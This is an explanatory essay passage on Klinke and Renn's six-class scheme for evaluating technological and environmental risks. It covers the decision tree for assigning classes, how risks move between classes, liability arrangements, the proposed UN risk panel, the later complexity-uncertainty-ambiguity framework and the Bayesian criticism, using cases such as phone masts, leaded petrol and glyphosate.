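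Researchers have also tested people who say that electromagnetic fields give them headaches or make them ill. By 2010 they had published 46 experiments with 1,175 such volunteers, in which neither the volunteers nor the staff knew whether a device was on. Together, the experiments gave no good evidence that the volunteers could detect the fields or that the fields caused their symptoms. Many felt ill, including when the device was off. In another experiment, Michael Witthöft and James Rubin told 147 people that they would be exposed to a wireless signal, after showing some of them a film about its dangers. There was no signal, yet more than half reported symptoms. These results support Klinke and Renn's earlier warning that fear itself could cause stress and physical complaints.

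### Whether the experts agree and are right

A risk belongs in the Medusa class only if experts largely agree that it is small. For mobile phones, this is mostly true of the evidence from people, though the animal experiments have kept a serious minority of scientists worried. The experts must also be right, which is much harder to show. The upper end of Karipidis's confidence interval allows for an increase in gliomas of 13 per cent. In a country with 80 million phone users and 4,800 gliomas a year, phones could then be responsible for up to:

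4,800 × 0.13 / 1.13 ≈ 550 cases a year

The best estimate of the risk is close to zero, and each user's risk would be tiny even in the worse case. But a tiny risk to almost everyone can add up, which is why the Council notes in its table that exposure to electromagnetic fields is high. Klinke and Renn therefore recommend some precaution until research confirms that the source is harmless.

However, Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found in experiments published in 2005 that reading about precautionary measures made people more worried about mobile phones. A stricter limit for masts may be reasonable, but it may also lead residents to conclude that the old limit was dangerous.

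Later evidence has weakened one of the Council's examples. According to the Bundesregierung summary, the Medusa class also includes fear of cancer from low levels of ionizing radiation, because the effect could not be shown statistically. A study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States has since found that deaths from solid cancers rise with the dose, even at fairly low doses. The fear therefore had some basis, although the experts were right that the danger was small. The average worker in the study received about 20 milligray, which would raise the risk of dying from such a cancer by roughly 1 per cent.

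Officials underestimated the danger of leaded petrol much more seriously. In October 1924, five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Newspapers raised the alarm, and New York and Philadelphia banned the sale of leaded petrol. In 1926, an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported that it had found no good grounds for a ban, as long as companies followed certain rules, and sales resumed. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that the real danger was slow poisoning from exhaust fumes. The committee asked for further studies, but for decades the government left most of the research to the industry. Scientists later showed that lead from petrol had damaged children's brains, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

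Leaded petrol was a Cassandra risk, with serious damage that came slowly. An official using the Council's scheme in 1926 could easily have put it in the Medusa class, because it provoked great public fear and the leading official assessment found little danger to ordinary drivers. Low damage and late damage look much the same in a short study, so the second Medusa strategy, further research, is essential even when the first results are reassuring, and it has to be done by someone who does not sell the product.

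In other cases people exaggerated the danger. Klinke and Renn describe how a newspaper in Augsburg bought a steam-driven printing press in 1824. The deputy editor announced that he would write his articles in a nearby park and never enter the print shop again. Another employee resigned because he feared for his life, and passers-by avoided the street. Steam presses soon became ordinary equipment. The danger was real, since steam boilers did sometimes explode in the nineteenth century. Steam became acceptable partly because of better engineering and regular inspection, which people's fear of explosions helped to bring about.

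### What people object to

The third condition is that people fear physical harm. If they object to something else, a health study cannot resolve their objection. Someone may sensibly oppose a harmless phone mast because they dislike its appearance, fear that their house will lose value, or resent the company for putting it up without asking.

The Bundesregierung text uses two pollution cases from New York State to show that protest can depend only weakly on the physical danger. At Love Canal in the late 1970s, residents learned that chemicals from a nearby factory had poisoned the soil. The authorities first moved only 26 people, mainly pregnant women and small children. After fierce protests, they offered within a week to pay for the relocation of another 239 homeowners, and eventually helped more than 550. About two thirds of residents, mostly younger people with children, thought the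 whole area was contaminated. The other third, many of them retired, considered the danger small and worried more about their homes losing value.

In the other community, the solvent trichloroethylene (TCE) had entered the groundwater, and many households drank the contaminated water from their wells. Residents showed hardly any concern during more than four years of testing. Many had handled the solvent at work, depended on local factories for jobs and trusted the local authorities. They complained about engineers drilling on private land and the cost of the tests. IARC has since classified TCE as a cause of cancer in people.

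Both groups faced industrial chemicals whose effects they could not judge for themselves. Trust, familiarity and personal circumstances largely explain why one group protested and the other didn't. Trust is not always desirable, though. Building confidence would have been the wrong response in the community that didn't protest, because its residents were already more confident than the evidence justified.

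### The deficit view and the reply

Critics can object that the Medusa class assumes the public is ignorant. Social scientists call this the deficit view, which holds that people reject a technology because they lack knowledge and will accept it once experts explain the facts. The definition of Medusa does seem to assume this, because experts decide that the risk is small and then treat the public's disagreement as the problem.

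The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which farmers had knowledge that government scientists lacked. After rain brought fallout from Chernobyl to the hills of Cumbria in 1986, the British government restricted the sale of sheep. It expected the problem to pass within three weeks, but lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Its scientists had relied on studies of clay soils, which hold radioactive caesium so firmly that plants absorb little of it. In the acidic, peaty soils of the hills, grass kept taking up the caesium. Scientists also penned sheep on small plots for an experiment, although farmers told them that hill sheep would not thrive in pens. The scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason.

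Klinke and Renn partly anticipated this objection, and their position does not fit a simple deficit view. They write that clarifying the facts will not by itself convince people that a Medusa risk is normal. They want affected people to take part in decisions and licensing so that they can weigh the remaining uncertainty themselves. They also accept that people may put up with harm for a good reason, and may refuse even a very small risk if someone imposes it on them.

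Other passages are harder to defend. The Council wanted independent institutions to tell the public that many fears are purely hypothetical, and Klinke and Renn see participation partly as a way to make people aware that a risk is normal. If experts have already settled the answer, residents cannot affect the decision by taking part. The reply is convincing only if people who have understood the evidence may still say no. Klinke and Renn call for informed consent, which seems to imply this, but they do not explain what happens when one neighbourhood refuses a mast that the whole city needs.

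British policy on phone masts is an example of limited public participation. In 2000 an expert group under the biologist William Stewart found no general risk to the health of people living near masts, but concluded that masts could affect their well-being indirectly. It recommended the full planning procedure for every new mast. The government improved public consultation but kept a simplified procedure for most masts up to 15 metres high. It also told local authorities that they should not need to consider health concerns any further if a mast met the international exposure limits. Residents could therefore comment on a mast's location and appearance, but the health fears that had brought many of them to the meetings had almost no influence on the decision.

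## How a risk is assigned to a class and moves between classes

Klinke and Renn's 2002 paper presents the classification as a decision tree in which an official answers up to five questions about a risk. Some answers place the risk in a class or an area, and others lead to the next question. The result is provisional because research can change it, as can measures that reduce the danger.

### The five questions

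1. Do scientists know anything about the risk? If nobody has any idea what harm an activity might do, the risk leaves the tree without a class. CFCs were in this position in the 1950s.
2. Does the risk exceed a threshold on one of the criteria? If not, it belongs in the normal area and needs only routine management, like a household waste dump.
3. Do experts know roughly how much damage is possible? If not, the risk goes to Pythia, as BSE did, or to Pandora's Box if the damage would also be widespread and lasting (at least on the 1999 definition of the two classes).
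4. Could the damage be catastrophic, and how probable is it? If the probability is low, the risk goes to Damocles, like a nuclear reactor. If the probability is unknown, it goes to Cyclops, like an earthquake. If the probability is high and the damage comes after a long delay, it goes to Cassandra.
5. Is strong public fear and protest the only reason why the risk exceeds a threshold? If so, it goes to Medusa, like a mobile phone mast.

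The order of the questions prevents a possible catastrophe from being treated mainly as a problem of public confidence. Nuclear power has provoked at least as much protest as phone masts, but the decision tree assigns it to the Damocles class at the fourth question. The drawback is that the Damocles strategies do not address protest. Klinke and Renn compensate with a general rule that any risk needs public deliberation if people dispute its class or the measures against it.

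Some risks reach the end of the tree without a class. A mine, for example, might produce waste that will keep one small river lifeless for 300 years. The damage lasts too long for the normal area, but experts know its extent, it is not catastrophic, and nobody protests. The Pandora measures, such as limits on releases, would suit this case best, although hardly anything about it is uncertain.

### Risks that nobody knows about

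The Council covered unknown risks in a separate part of its 1998 report, with a chapter on avoiding "future ozone holes". A government cannot take specific measures against a danger nobody has thought of. According to the German federal government, the Council mainly proposed producing knowledge "in stock" through broad basic research without a specific purpose, because research that starts only when a danger appears may come too late.

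The history of CFCs supports this advice. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, mainly because they might help trace how air moves. He thought they posed no conceivable hazard. His measurements led Sherwood Rowland to ask what happened to the gases. A research programme on the dangers of refrigerators would probably not have funded Lovelock's voyage.

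The federal government said that the Council's advice supported its own efforts, and that it spent more than a billion marks a year on environmental research. It described this research as a search for ways to avoid harm and use the environment sustainably. Part of the money it listed was for reactor safety and nuclear waste disposal. Such work is useful, but it deals with dangers already identified.

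Research into unknown risks also has no natural limit, because nobody can calculate what spending another million would achieve. Leaving room for mistakes is a cheaper form of protection. Klinke and Renn want engineers to develop more "forgiving" technologies, which tolerate many human errors and give people time to react. For example, a plant that takes three days to overheat is safer than one that takes three minutes, whatever causes the fault.

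### Where the thresholds lie

The whole procedure depends on the second question because it assigns most risks to the normal area. The 2002 paper words the rule badly, calling a risk normal if it falls below "any one" of the thresholds and special if it exceeds "any one" of them. A solvent that makes few people ill but stays in groundwater for a century would be both normal and special, because it falls below the threshold for damage and exceeds the one for persistency.

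It makes sense to read a normal risk as falling below every threshold and a special risk as exceeding at least one. This reading agrees with the 1998 report. On the other reading, a low value on one criterion could cancel out an extreme value on another.

The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a panel sets thresholds on eight criteria, that one risk in ten exceeds each of them, and that the criteria are unrelated. On the sensible reading, the share of risks that need special treatment is:

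1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%

If a single low value were enough to make a risk normal, only one risk in 100 million would need special treatment.

Even the sensible reading causes difficulties, because the Council expected most risks to be normal. If the criteria were independent, then to keep special cases down to one in ten, the panel would have to set each threshold so high that only about 1.3 per cent of risks exceeded it. Some criteria are correlated, so the thresholds could be somewhat lower. But adding a criterion, even for good reasons, enlarges the special area unless the panel raises the thresholds again.

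A Dutch guideline for dangerous installations, for example, sets numerical thresholds based on deaths. An accident that kills at least ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least a hundred no more than once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer, which reflects a strong aversion to large accidents. Numerical thresholds for irreversibility or public distress would be much harder to agree on.

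### Near-certain disasters and car accidents

A risk of large, nearly certain damage belongs in the prohibited area and outside the six classes, unless a long delay before the damage makes it a Cassandra risk. Klinke and Renn write that such risks are rare in technology, where larger accidents tend to be less probable, but frequent in nature.

A prohibition helps least with natural hazards, because a government can't shut down a volcano the way it can a factory. In November 2023, Iceland evacuated the town of Grindavík when magma rose beneath it, and the state later offered to buy people's homes. In such a case, "prohibited" can only mean that people should not live there, and the decision tree doesn't cover how officials should warn, move and compensate them.

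The tree also does not account for many small accidents that add up. A fatal car crash usually kills one or two people, engineers understand its causes, and insurers know how often it happens. Cars therefore count as a normal risk at the second question. Yet about 7,800 people died on German roads in 1998, the year of the Council's report, far more than in any German industrial accident since the Second World War.

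Routine management has worked fairly well here. By 2024 the number had fallen to about 2,800, partly because of safer cars, better emergency medicine and stricter rules on alcohol. A normal risk can therefore cause a great deal of harm. The Council's suggestion that governments might deregulate further in the normal area calls for some caution, because a law that applies to millions of small events can save more lives than a special strategy for a rare one.

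The classification of road traffic depends on whether an official assesses one crash or a year of traffic. A single fatal crash is a small event, but thousands of people will almost certainly die on the roads next year. An official who classified road traffic as a whole would find large damage with a probability close to one and would have to put it in the prohibited area.

Reactors raise the same problem. A core melt in a particular reactor next year is very unlikely, but Rose and Sweeting estimate that one somewhere in the world within ten years is more likely than not. Many core melts release little radioactivity, so another Chernobyl is much less likely. Officials should therefore choose the unit (such as one reactor or all reactors) and the period before they answer the first question, and use the same ones when they compare two technologies.

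### How risks move

Klinke and Renn want to move risks into the normal area, where ordinary regulators, insurers and emergency services can deal with them. A risk may pass through several classes on the way. They do not aim to reduce any risk to zero.

Two kinds of measure can move a risk out of its class. Research and liability rules improve knowledge of the risk, which typically moves it from Pandora to Pythia, then to Cyclops, and then to Damocles or Medusa. As it moves, management relies less on precaution and more on calculation. Regulation reduces the danger itself, for example by making accidents smaller or rarer, limiting how far a substance spreads, or shortening how long the damage lasts. It can move a risk one class further or straight into the normal area.

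A move between classes necessarily makes people safer only if the risk itself has been reduced. If seismologists discover that a fault moves every 300 years, the earthquake risk leaves the Cyclops class, but the city's buildings remain just as weak until someone acts on that knowledge. A government that funded only research could therefore report that several risks had moved to better understood classes without having prevented any deaths.

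### The fictitious substance

Klinke and Renn illustrate these movements with an imaginary substance that people use in many countries. The substance is highly persistent, and there are reasonable grounds to think its effects are irreversible. It starts in Pandora's Box, in the upper third of the transitional area, because the range of uncertainty reaches into the prohibited area. Klinke and Renn give no figures, so the figures below are invented.

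At first, toxicologists might estimate that the substance will kill between zero and 50,000 people, while society would accept no more than 10,000 deaths. The two main strategies are to learn more and to limit the danger.

If research confirms the suspicion, governments urgently need a substitute or a ban, and the risk moves into the prohibited area. If damage appears long after exposure, a ban can do little about harm from past exposure, and Klinke and Renn move the risk to Cassandra. This part of their argument is a little misleading, because such a delay is no reason to postpone a ban. A ban on asbestos could not save workers who had already inhaled the dust, but it could protect everyone who had not.

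If people can limit the spread of the substance, for example by using it only inside closed plants, Klinke and Renn move the risk to Pythia, because its probability and damage are both still very uncertain. If toxicologists then find that a leak from one plant could kill 2,000 people, the possible damage is known but still too large for the normal area, so the risk moves to Cyclops.

Cyclops is the junction in their diagram, because several different findings or measures can lead out of it.

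| What happens next | Where the risk goes |
|---|---|
| The probability proves to be low, but the damage remains high | Sword of Damocles |
| The probability proves to be high, and the damage comes after a long delay | Cassandra |
| The probability proves to be high, and there is no long delay | Prohibited area, with a ban or rapid substitution |
| Technical measures reduce the damage to an ordinary level | Normal area |

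If engineers estimate that a plant will leak once in 10,000 years, the substance is assigned to the Damocles class. The expected damage is 0.2 deaths a year. Suppose the company then divides its stock among many small tanks, far enough apart that a leak empties only one and kills at most 20 people. Even if leaks become ten times as frequent, the expected damage falls to 0.02 deaths a year. More importantly, the local hospital can probably cope with the worst case.

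If nobody can make the possible accident smaller, society has to decide whether the benefits justify tolerating it at a low probability. If they do not, the risk moves into the prohibited area. Research cannot settle this question, because two people may agree on all the figures and still disagree about how much the product is worth.

Each move amounts to going through the tree again with one changed answer, so the scheme is easier to use than the diagram's many arrows suggest. In their example, however, Klinke and Renn later overlook the substance's persistence, which was part of what made it special at the start. Smaller tanks reduce the number of deaths, but the soil around a leaking tank may still be poisoned for a century. If exceeding one threshold is enough to keep a substance in the transitional area, this one stays there until the company also finds a way to contain or clean up a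 leak, or replaces the substance.

### The detour through Medusa

A risk from any class may pass through the Medusa class on its way to the normal area when measures have made the danger small but the public doesn't believe it. Klinke and Renn's example is the transport of German nuclear waste in "Castor" casks, which led to large protests. They considered the danger to health low because radiation had exceeded the limits only in isolated cases. They add that many regulators, after long experience of public disputes, may prefer to ban such an activity even though the risk is normal according to the figures.

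They recommend giving people more control over regulation, letting them take part directly, and requiring operators to follow the law. They also recommend always checking whether the measures have reduced the risk as intended. This check is essential because a person standing beside the railway line can't tell a risk that has become normal from one that officials merely describe as normal.

The Castor case shows why people might want the check. In May 1998 the environment minister, Angela Merkel, stopped the transports after it emerged that power companies had known for years about excessive contamination on casks and wagons and had not told the authorities. The radiation may well have been harmless, but the protesters were right that the operators had not been open with them. Transports to the store at Gorleben resumed in 2001, again under heavy police protection. The companies' own conduct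 had caused the loss of trust, so better information about radiation could have done little to repair it.

Risks can also move away from the normal area. A river's flood risk moves from Damocles to Cyclops when building upstream makes the old flood records useless, and leaded petrol turned out to be a Cassandra risk after experts had reassured the public. The diagram shows typical movements, which Klinke and Renn say require continuous monitoring, time and money. If a government stops monitoring a risk once it has become normal, it may not notice the risk becoming special again.

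### Who decides on the class

Klinke and Renn would leave classification in most cases to scientific advisory bodies or to specialists in risk management agencies. They think it can happen "almost automatically" if the experts agree about the data. But they also insist that classification is not a scientific task and serves political decisions. These views are compatible if a democratic process has already set the criteria and thresholds, and the experts only have to measure risks against them.

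If the experts disagree, a scientific body first collects the data and each side's arguments. Klinke and Renn suggest using the "pedigree" scheme of Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, which grades a number by the method used to produce it. An accident rate based on thousands of reactor-years of experience would get a better grade than one calculated from a model of an unbuilt reactor. A political body then weighs the evidence and its uncertainties and decides on the class.

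The third route is for risks that have aroused strong public opposition. Scientists, politicians and citizens, including groups that the decision affects, should then discuss the classification together. Klinke and Renn argue that nobody can combine expert opinion with public concerns without asking the public what those concerns are.

The Council itself assigned 21 global risks to classes and sent the results to the ministries for the environment and research. Klinke and Renn mention no public discussion of these assignments, although they included genetically modified crops and electromagnetic fields, two of the most disputed risks of the time. The Council could reasonably offer a first proposal, but the class of those two risks was still open under the procedure its own authors recommended.

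The 2002 paper proposes a risk characterization panel to assign risks to classes. The panel would have considerable power because the strategy for handling a risk depends on its class. A company that sells a disputed product would much rather see it in Medusa, which leads to talks with worried residents, than in Pythia, which leads to strict limits. The panel would therefore need members with no financial interest in the result and a duty to reopen a case when new evidence appears.

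The Council also expected citizens to be "mature" about risk, which the German federal government describes as meaning three things: being well informed, being involved as far as possible in critical decisions, and being willing to stand by a joint decision even if it later proves wrong. The last demand is fair to someone who had a real say, but much less fair to the neighbours of a plant whose objections were outvoted. The government pointed to the Aarhus Convention, signed in December 1998, which gives people rights to environmental information, to participation and to a hearing in court. These rights let people challenge a decision, which is somewhat at odds with expecting them to stand by it.

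### A risk panel for the United Nations

Global risks need someone to watch them across borders, so the Council proposed a United Nations Risk Assessment Panel. The panel would have had five tasks:

- running an early warning system
- evaluating the results of monitoring
- producing and distributing knowledge
- introducing an international procedure for evaluating risks
- choosing the most important subjects and setting safety margins for them

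It was meant to cover new risks that scientists could only begin to identify.

The federal government agreed that common methods and standards were needed, but doubted that they required a new body. It suggested that an existing organization, such as the World Health Organization or the UN Environment Programme, could take on the task. The General Assembly had just created a task force and a secretariat for reducing natural disasters, and Germany first wanted to see whether they worked. For a parliamentary hearing in November 2000, WBGU (2000) presented a larger plan for an "Earth Alliance", with scientific committees, an Earth Council, a stronger UN Environment Programme and new sources of funding.

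The United Nations never set up a panel with all five tasks. Instead, governments created separate panels on biodiversity in 2012 and on chemicals, waste and pollution in 2025, alongside the climate panel that had existed since 1988. The disaster secretariat is now the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. Specialized panels can study their subjects in much more depth than a general one, but no panel is clearly responsible for a new danger that falls outside those subjects, and the Council's proposal would have been most useful for such dangers.

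### Liability law and liability funds

The Council preferred to deal with risks as close to their source as possible. As edie reported, it wanted governments to step in only when insurance or environmental liability funds did not work. Because this approach requires liability rules that apply in every country, the Council called for liability law to be aligned worldwide.

The Council also saw liability as a way to produce knowledge. WBGU's *Liability* (2000) argues that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for unknown harmful effects and new ways to prevent damage, because this knowledge can reduce their costs. This is plausible for accidents, where the cause is usually obvious, but less so for slow poisoning, where victims still have to prove what made them ill, even if they do not have to prove negligence. A company may prefer not to study its own product, because the results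 may give victims the evidence they need. Independent research is therefore still necessary under strict liability.

International agreements have made slow progress. In January 2000 a dam at a mine near Baia Mare in Romania broke and released about 100,000 tonnes of wastewater containing cyanide into rivers that flow into the Danube. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the accident prompted a proposal for a binding protocol on damage from industrial accidents that pollute water. The protocol makes the operator strictly liable and others liable if they were at fault, but governments were reluctant to accept liability for states. They adopted it in Kyiv in 2003, but only Hungary ratified it in the following two decades.

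The Antarctic Treaty states agreed in 2005 on liability rules of the kind the German government had wanted, but twenty years later these had still not entered into force. The European Union succeeded with its 2004 directive, which makes the operators of many dangerous activities strictly liable for certain environmental damage. Neighbours with common courts and institutions could agree more easily than the whole world could, so the worldwide alignment the Council wants remains a distant goal.

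Liability funds should compensate victims and also encourage potential polluters to take precautions, according to WBGU's *Environmental liability funds* (2000). Whether they encourage precautions depends on how companies pay. A factory that cuts its annual emissions from 100 tonnes to 50 saves nothing if it pays a flat €1 million a year, but saves €500,000 a year if it pays €10,000 per tonne. But a charge per tonne treats all tonnes alike, so it works best when regulators already know which substances are most harmful.

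Such funds can work. When the Council wrote its report, international funds had been compensating victims of tanker oil spills for about twenty years. Companies that receive the oil pay into the funds according to how much they receive. This arrangement suits oil because a few large companies handle most of it and spills are easy to see.

In 2022, governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage from climate change in vulnerable countries. Contributions are voluntary, and the governments stated that the money does not imply liability or compensation. The fund can help victims of storms and floods, but it does not give polluters a reason to emit less.

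## From six classes to three problems, and the criticism of the scheme

Klinke and Renn's 2002 paper also sorts risks more simply, by whether complexity, uncertainty or ambiguity makes them hard to manage. Klinke and Renn matched each of these three problems to two of the six classes and to one kind of discussion. Several of these matches are poor, and most of their later work uses the three problems without the Greek names.

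### Three problems and three discourses

Complexity means that many causes interact, so it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular cause. A farm worker with a damaged liver may have handled six pesticides, some of which strengthen one another's effects, and may also drink alcohol. Uncertainty means low confidence in the supposed causal chain, for any of the reasons that make up incertitude. Ambiguity means that people can legitimately draw different conclusions from the same data. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, give the example of pesticide residues in food, where most analysts agree that the risk is extremely low, yet many people demand strict rules.

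The problems often occur together. If scientists cannot untangle the causes, uncertainty grows, and complexity and uncertainty both make ambiguity more likely. But a simple and almost certain effect can also be controversial. Engineers can predict quite well how loud the night flights at a new airport will be, but the neighbours may still disagree with the airline about whether anyone should have to put up with the noise.

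| Problem | Classes | Strategy | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Damocles, Cyclops | risk-based | epistemological discourse |
| Uncertainty | Pythia, Pandora's Box | precaution-based | reflective discourse |
| Ambiguity | Cassandra, Medusa | discourse-based | participatory discourse |

In an epistemological discourse, experts try to agree on the facts and clarify where they still differ. In a reflective discourse, interest groups join the experts to decide how much uncertainty to accept in exchange for a future benefit. In a participatory discourse, the people affected look for a solution that fits their interests and values, for instance through mediation.

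In 1999, Klinke and Renn called the strategy for Damocles and Cyclops "science-based". The new name, "risk-based", is better because the old one implied that precaution and public deliberation did not need science. A persistent chemical needs at least as much research as a dam. The strategy for dams differs in that officials can rely on a calculated risk.

In their 2006 article, Klinke and Renn use "science-based" again, though they also write that Cyclops needs a mix of "risk-based" and precautionary measures. They put all floods back in the Cyclops class and refer to "eight criteria" shortly after listing nine. They probably reused older text, so the return of the old label is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

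### Where the labels fit badly

Complexity describes a nuclear reactor well but a meteorite impact poorly, though both are in the Damocles class. A reactor has thousands of parts that can fail in combination, whereas an astronomer can say most of what matters about an impact from the object's size, speed and orbit.

Cyclops fits worse, because its distinguishing feature is an unknown probability, which is uncertainty by Klinke and Renn's own definition. Earthquakes may well have complex causes, but so do reactor accidents, so complexity does not distinguish the class. The label matters because it determines who takes part in the discussion. A city on a fault has to decide how much to spend on strengthening its schools against an earthquake that may come next year or in 300 years. This is a question about how much uncertainty to accept, which calls for a reflective discourse, but under the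 2002 mapping it would go to a discussion among experts.

Klinke and Renn also treat the delay between cause and damage oddly. They list long delays among the sources of complexity, but they call Cassandra, the class that requires a long delay, ambiguous.

Ambiguity is the least convincing of the three labels. It requires several legitimate readings of the same data, but in Cassandra and Medusa there is one correct reading, which people fail to accept or act on. The evidence on phone masts, for example, is ambiguous only if the opponents' reading of it is legitimate, in which case experts have no grounds for correcting them.

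The best defence of the label "ambiguity" is that it refers to values, but ambiguity about values is too common to distinguish these two classes from the other four. Residents may agree that a mast will give nobody cancer and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to put it next to a school. Economists who agree about the damage from climate change in 2100 may choose different discount rates. The label therefore applies to both classes, but it also applies to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, since people who agree on the accident rate of a reactor can still disagree about whether to build it.

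The recommended measures also fit this defence badly. In the 2006 article, Klinke and Renn begin with "consciousness-building" for Cassandra and "confidence-building" for Medusa. Both aim to change how people respond to settled facts, which is closer to the deficit view of the public than to negotiation between people with different values. Public participation comes later, although it ought to come first if the problem is defined this way.

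### A dispute among experts

In 1999 Klinke and Renn used the term "ambiguity management" for conflicts both among experts and between experts and social groups. The six classes mainly cover the second kind, because a risk belongs to Medusa only if experts agree that it is small, and to Cassandra only if they agree that it is large.

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, shows the difficulty. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Eight months later, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. EFSA had also looked at unpublished company studies, but the two bodies interpreted some of the same mouse experiments differently. The cancer agency gave weight to tumours that became more common as the dose rose. EFSA gave more weight to the fact that no single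 dosed group differed significantly from the controls, and noted that untreated mice in other experiments had developed similar numbers of tumours.

An official who put glyphosate through the decision tree would soon have to say whether experts know roughly how much damage is possible. If she follows EFSA, the damage is low and public protest is strong, so the weedkiller goes to Medusa and the government should mainly build confidence. If she treats the experts' disagreement as a sign that nobody knows, it goes to Pythia and the government should apply strict precaution. She could reach either answer from the same data. Neither class fits very well, because the experts had a great deal of data and disagreed about what it meant.

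The classes cover only some disputes among experts. A risk fits Cyclops if experts disagree only about the probability of a catastrophe, and Pythia or Pandora's Box if they also disagree about the damage. There is no obvious class for a dispute only about the damage, or for one about how to interpret results that everyone accepts. The second gap is serious because, according to Klinke and Renn, most scientific disputes over risk are about what the findings mean for health and the environment, not about measurements or methods.

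The procedure does allow for disagreement, since a political body chooses the class after hearing both sides. That is a sensible way to reach a decision, but the body still has to choose one of six labels, and the label does not show that a large minority of the experts would have chosen another.

### What became of the classes

Renn led the work on *Risk Governance: Towards an Integrative Approach*, a 2005 white paper from the International Risk Governance Council, which was founded in Geneva in 2003 to improve how governments and companies handle risk. The paper recommends choosing a management strategy according to whether a risk is simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous. The simple category covers much of the earlier scheme's normal area, where routine measures are enough.

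The white paper also distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about what a result means, for example whether a small change in the blood is a sign of harm. The glyphosate dispute is a fairly clear case of this. Normative ambiguity is disagreement about what people should have to tolerate, and the airport dispute is a clear case.

Another addition distinguishes the source of a danger from whatever is exposed to it. With a new virus, for example, a government can act on the source by restricting dangerous laboratory work. It can also make the exposed population more resilient by keeping spare hospital beds. The second approach is more useful when nobody knows where the danger will come from.

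Several examples in the white paper depart from the 2002 mapping. The white paper uses earthquakes, a Cyclops risk labelled complex in the mapping, as an example of high uncertainty, and nuclear power, the standard case of Damocles, as an example of conflicting values. It uses low doses of non-ionizing radiation, such as those from phones and power lines, as an example of interpretative ambiguity, although their place in the Medusa class rested on the assumption that experts largely agreed about them.

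In its shorter introduction to the framework, IRGC (2017) treats risk assessment and concern assessment as separate parts of the appraisal. Scientists estimate the physical harm, and social researchers study what people associate with the risk and what worries them. This solves one problem with Medusa, because an official can investigate public fears without first deciding that they are unfounded. Researchers also study public concerns about a reactor, even though the decision tree assigns it to Damocles before reaching the question about protest.

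Klinke and Renn still describe all six classes under their Greek names in the 2006 article, which came out only a few months after the white paper. They again defend the names as a record of radical change, in this case the move from small farming and hunting to organized agriculture. This reading of the stories does not show that six is the right number of classes.

The article adds a fourth problem, "ripple effects", which are consequences that spread into other fields and countries. BSE, for example, made people ill, but it also closed export markets and damaged trust in the British government. Klinke and Renn assign two classes and a discourse to each of the other three problems. They assign neither to ripple effects and call only for international and interdisciplinary mechanisms to deal with them.

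The classes became less prominent after that. Renn and Klinke based their articles of 2011 and 2012 on complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. Marjolein van Asselt, a Dutch researcher on uncertainty, co-wrote the first. In 2014 Renn proposed another typology, which sorted emerging risks into six patterns without mythological names, including system breakdown risks and psychosomatic risks.

Klinke and Renn do not seem to have published a reason for dropping the names. One likely reason is that a single risk can involve several problems. If each of the three problems can be present or absent, there are eight combinations, but the 2002 mapping covers only the three in which one problem occurs alone. A reactor can involve all three problems, because its machinery is complex, the height of the next tsunami is uncertain, and people disagree about who should live near it. An official can deal with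 all three under the white paper, but under the class system she has only one main approach.

The three-problem scheme also loses the useful special treatment of persistent dangers, because it classes both Pythia and Pandora's Box as "uncertain" risks. An official who uses only the three problems should therefore still ask how long the damage would last and how far it would spread.

Outside Renn's circle, the scheme seems to have been discussed more than used. Germany's expert council on the environment cited it in 2004 when discussing genetically modified crops, and German environmental researchers were still discussing it in 2013. In Norway, Jan Hovden of the university in Trondheim drew on it extensively in his work on risk and vulnerability, according to the blog post *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* (2010). The blogger liked the approach but was already asking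 what had happened to it. No government seems to have made the six classes part of its formal procedure for approving a technology.

### The Bayesian criticism

The most direct criticism concerns what a probability is. Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006) argue in *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation* that risk would be simpler and easier to describe if it were understood differently. They propose an alternative set of characteristics and choose a strategy based on how a risk scores on them.

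Klinke and Renn treat a probability as an estimate of how often something happens, which can be close to the true frequency or far from it. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk analyst, takes the Bayesian view that a probability expresses how uncertain somebody is, given what they know. A new type of reactor, for example, will either melt down in the next forty years or not. Nobody will ever run a million identical copies to find its "true" accident rate, so it makes little sense to say that the rate exists but is unknown.

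This view creates a difficulty for Cyclops. An analyst can always state a probability, even for a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm, so strictly speaking no risk has an "unknown" probability. Risks differ instead in how much knowledge supports the stated probability.

A Bayesian can still express the difference between Damocles and Cyclops. Suppose that engineers give each of two dams a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year. For the first dam, their knowledge is worth ten failures in 10,000 years of operating similar dams. For the second, they are mostly guessing, and they treat the guess as worth a tenth of a failure in 100 years. A dam of each type then fails in the following year. The new estimates are:

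first type: (10 + 1) / (10,000 + 1) ≈ 0.0011

second type: (0.1 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.011

Both estimates began at the same value, but the first rises by a tenth while the second becomes eleven times as high. Only the first was reliable enough to plan around. The Damocles dam and the Cyclops dam therefore differ in how much one new fact can change the estimate, and an analyst can describe this difference without calling any probability unknown.

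The criticism is right about the concepts, but it changes less in practice than one might expect. The owner of the second dam should still pay for research, because cheap information could alter her decision, and she should still make the possible flood smaller where she can. The criticism mainly clarifies that research improves the evidence behind the estimate and does not uncover a fixed number.

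The Bayesian approach can also mislead officials, because one who sees only "1 in 1,000" for both dams will treat them alike. In *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk* (2010), Aven warns that the way analysts set up a description of risk can hide important aspects of it. A Bayesian analyst therefore has to report both the number and the knowledge behind it, which brings back much of what Klinke and Renn called incertitude.

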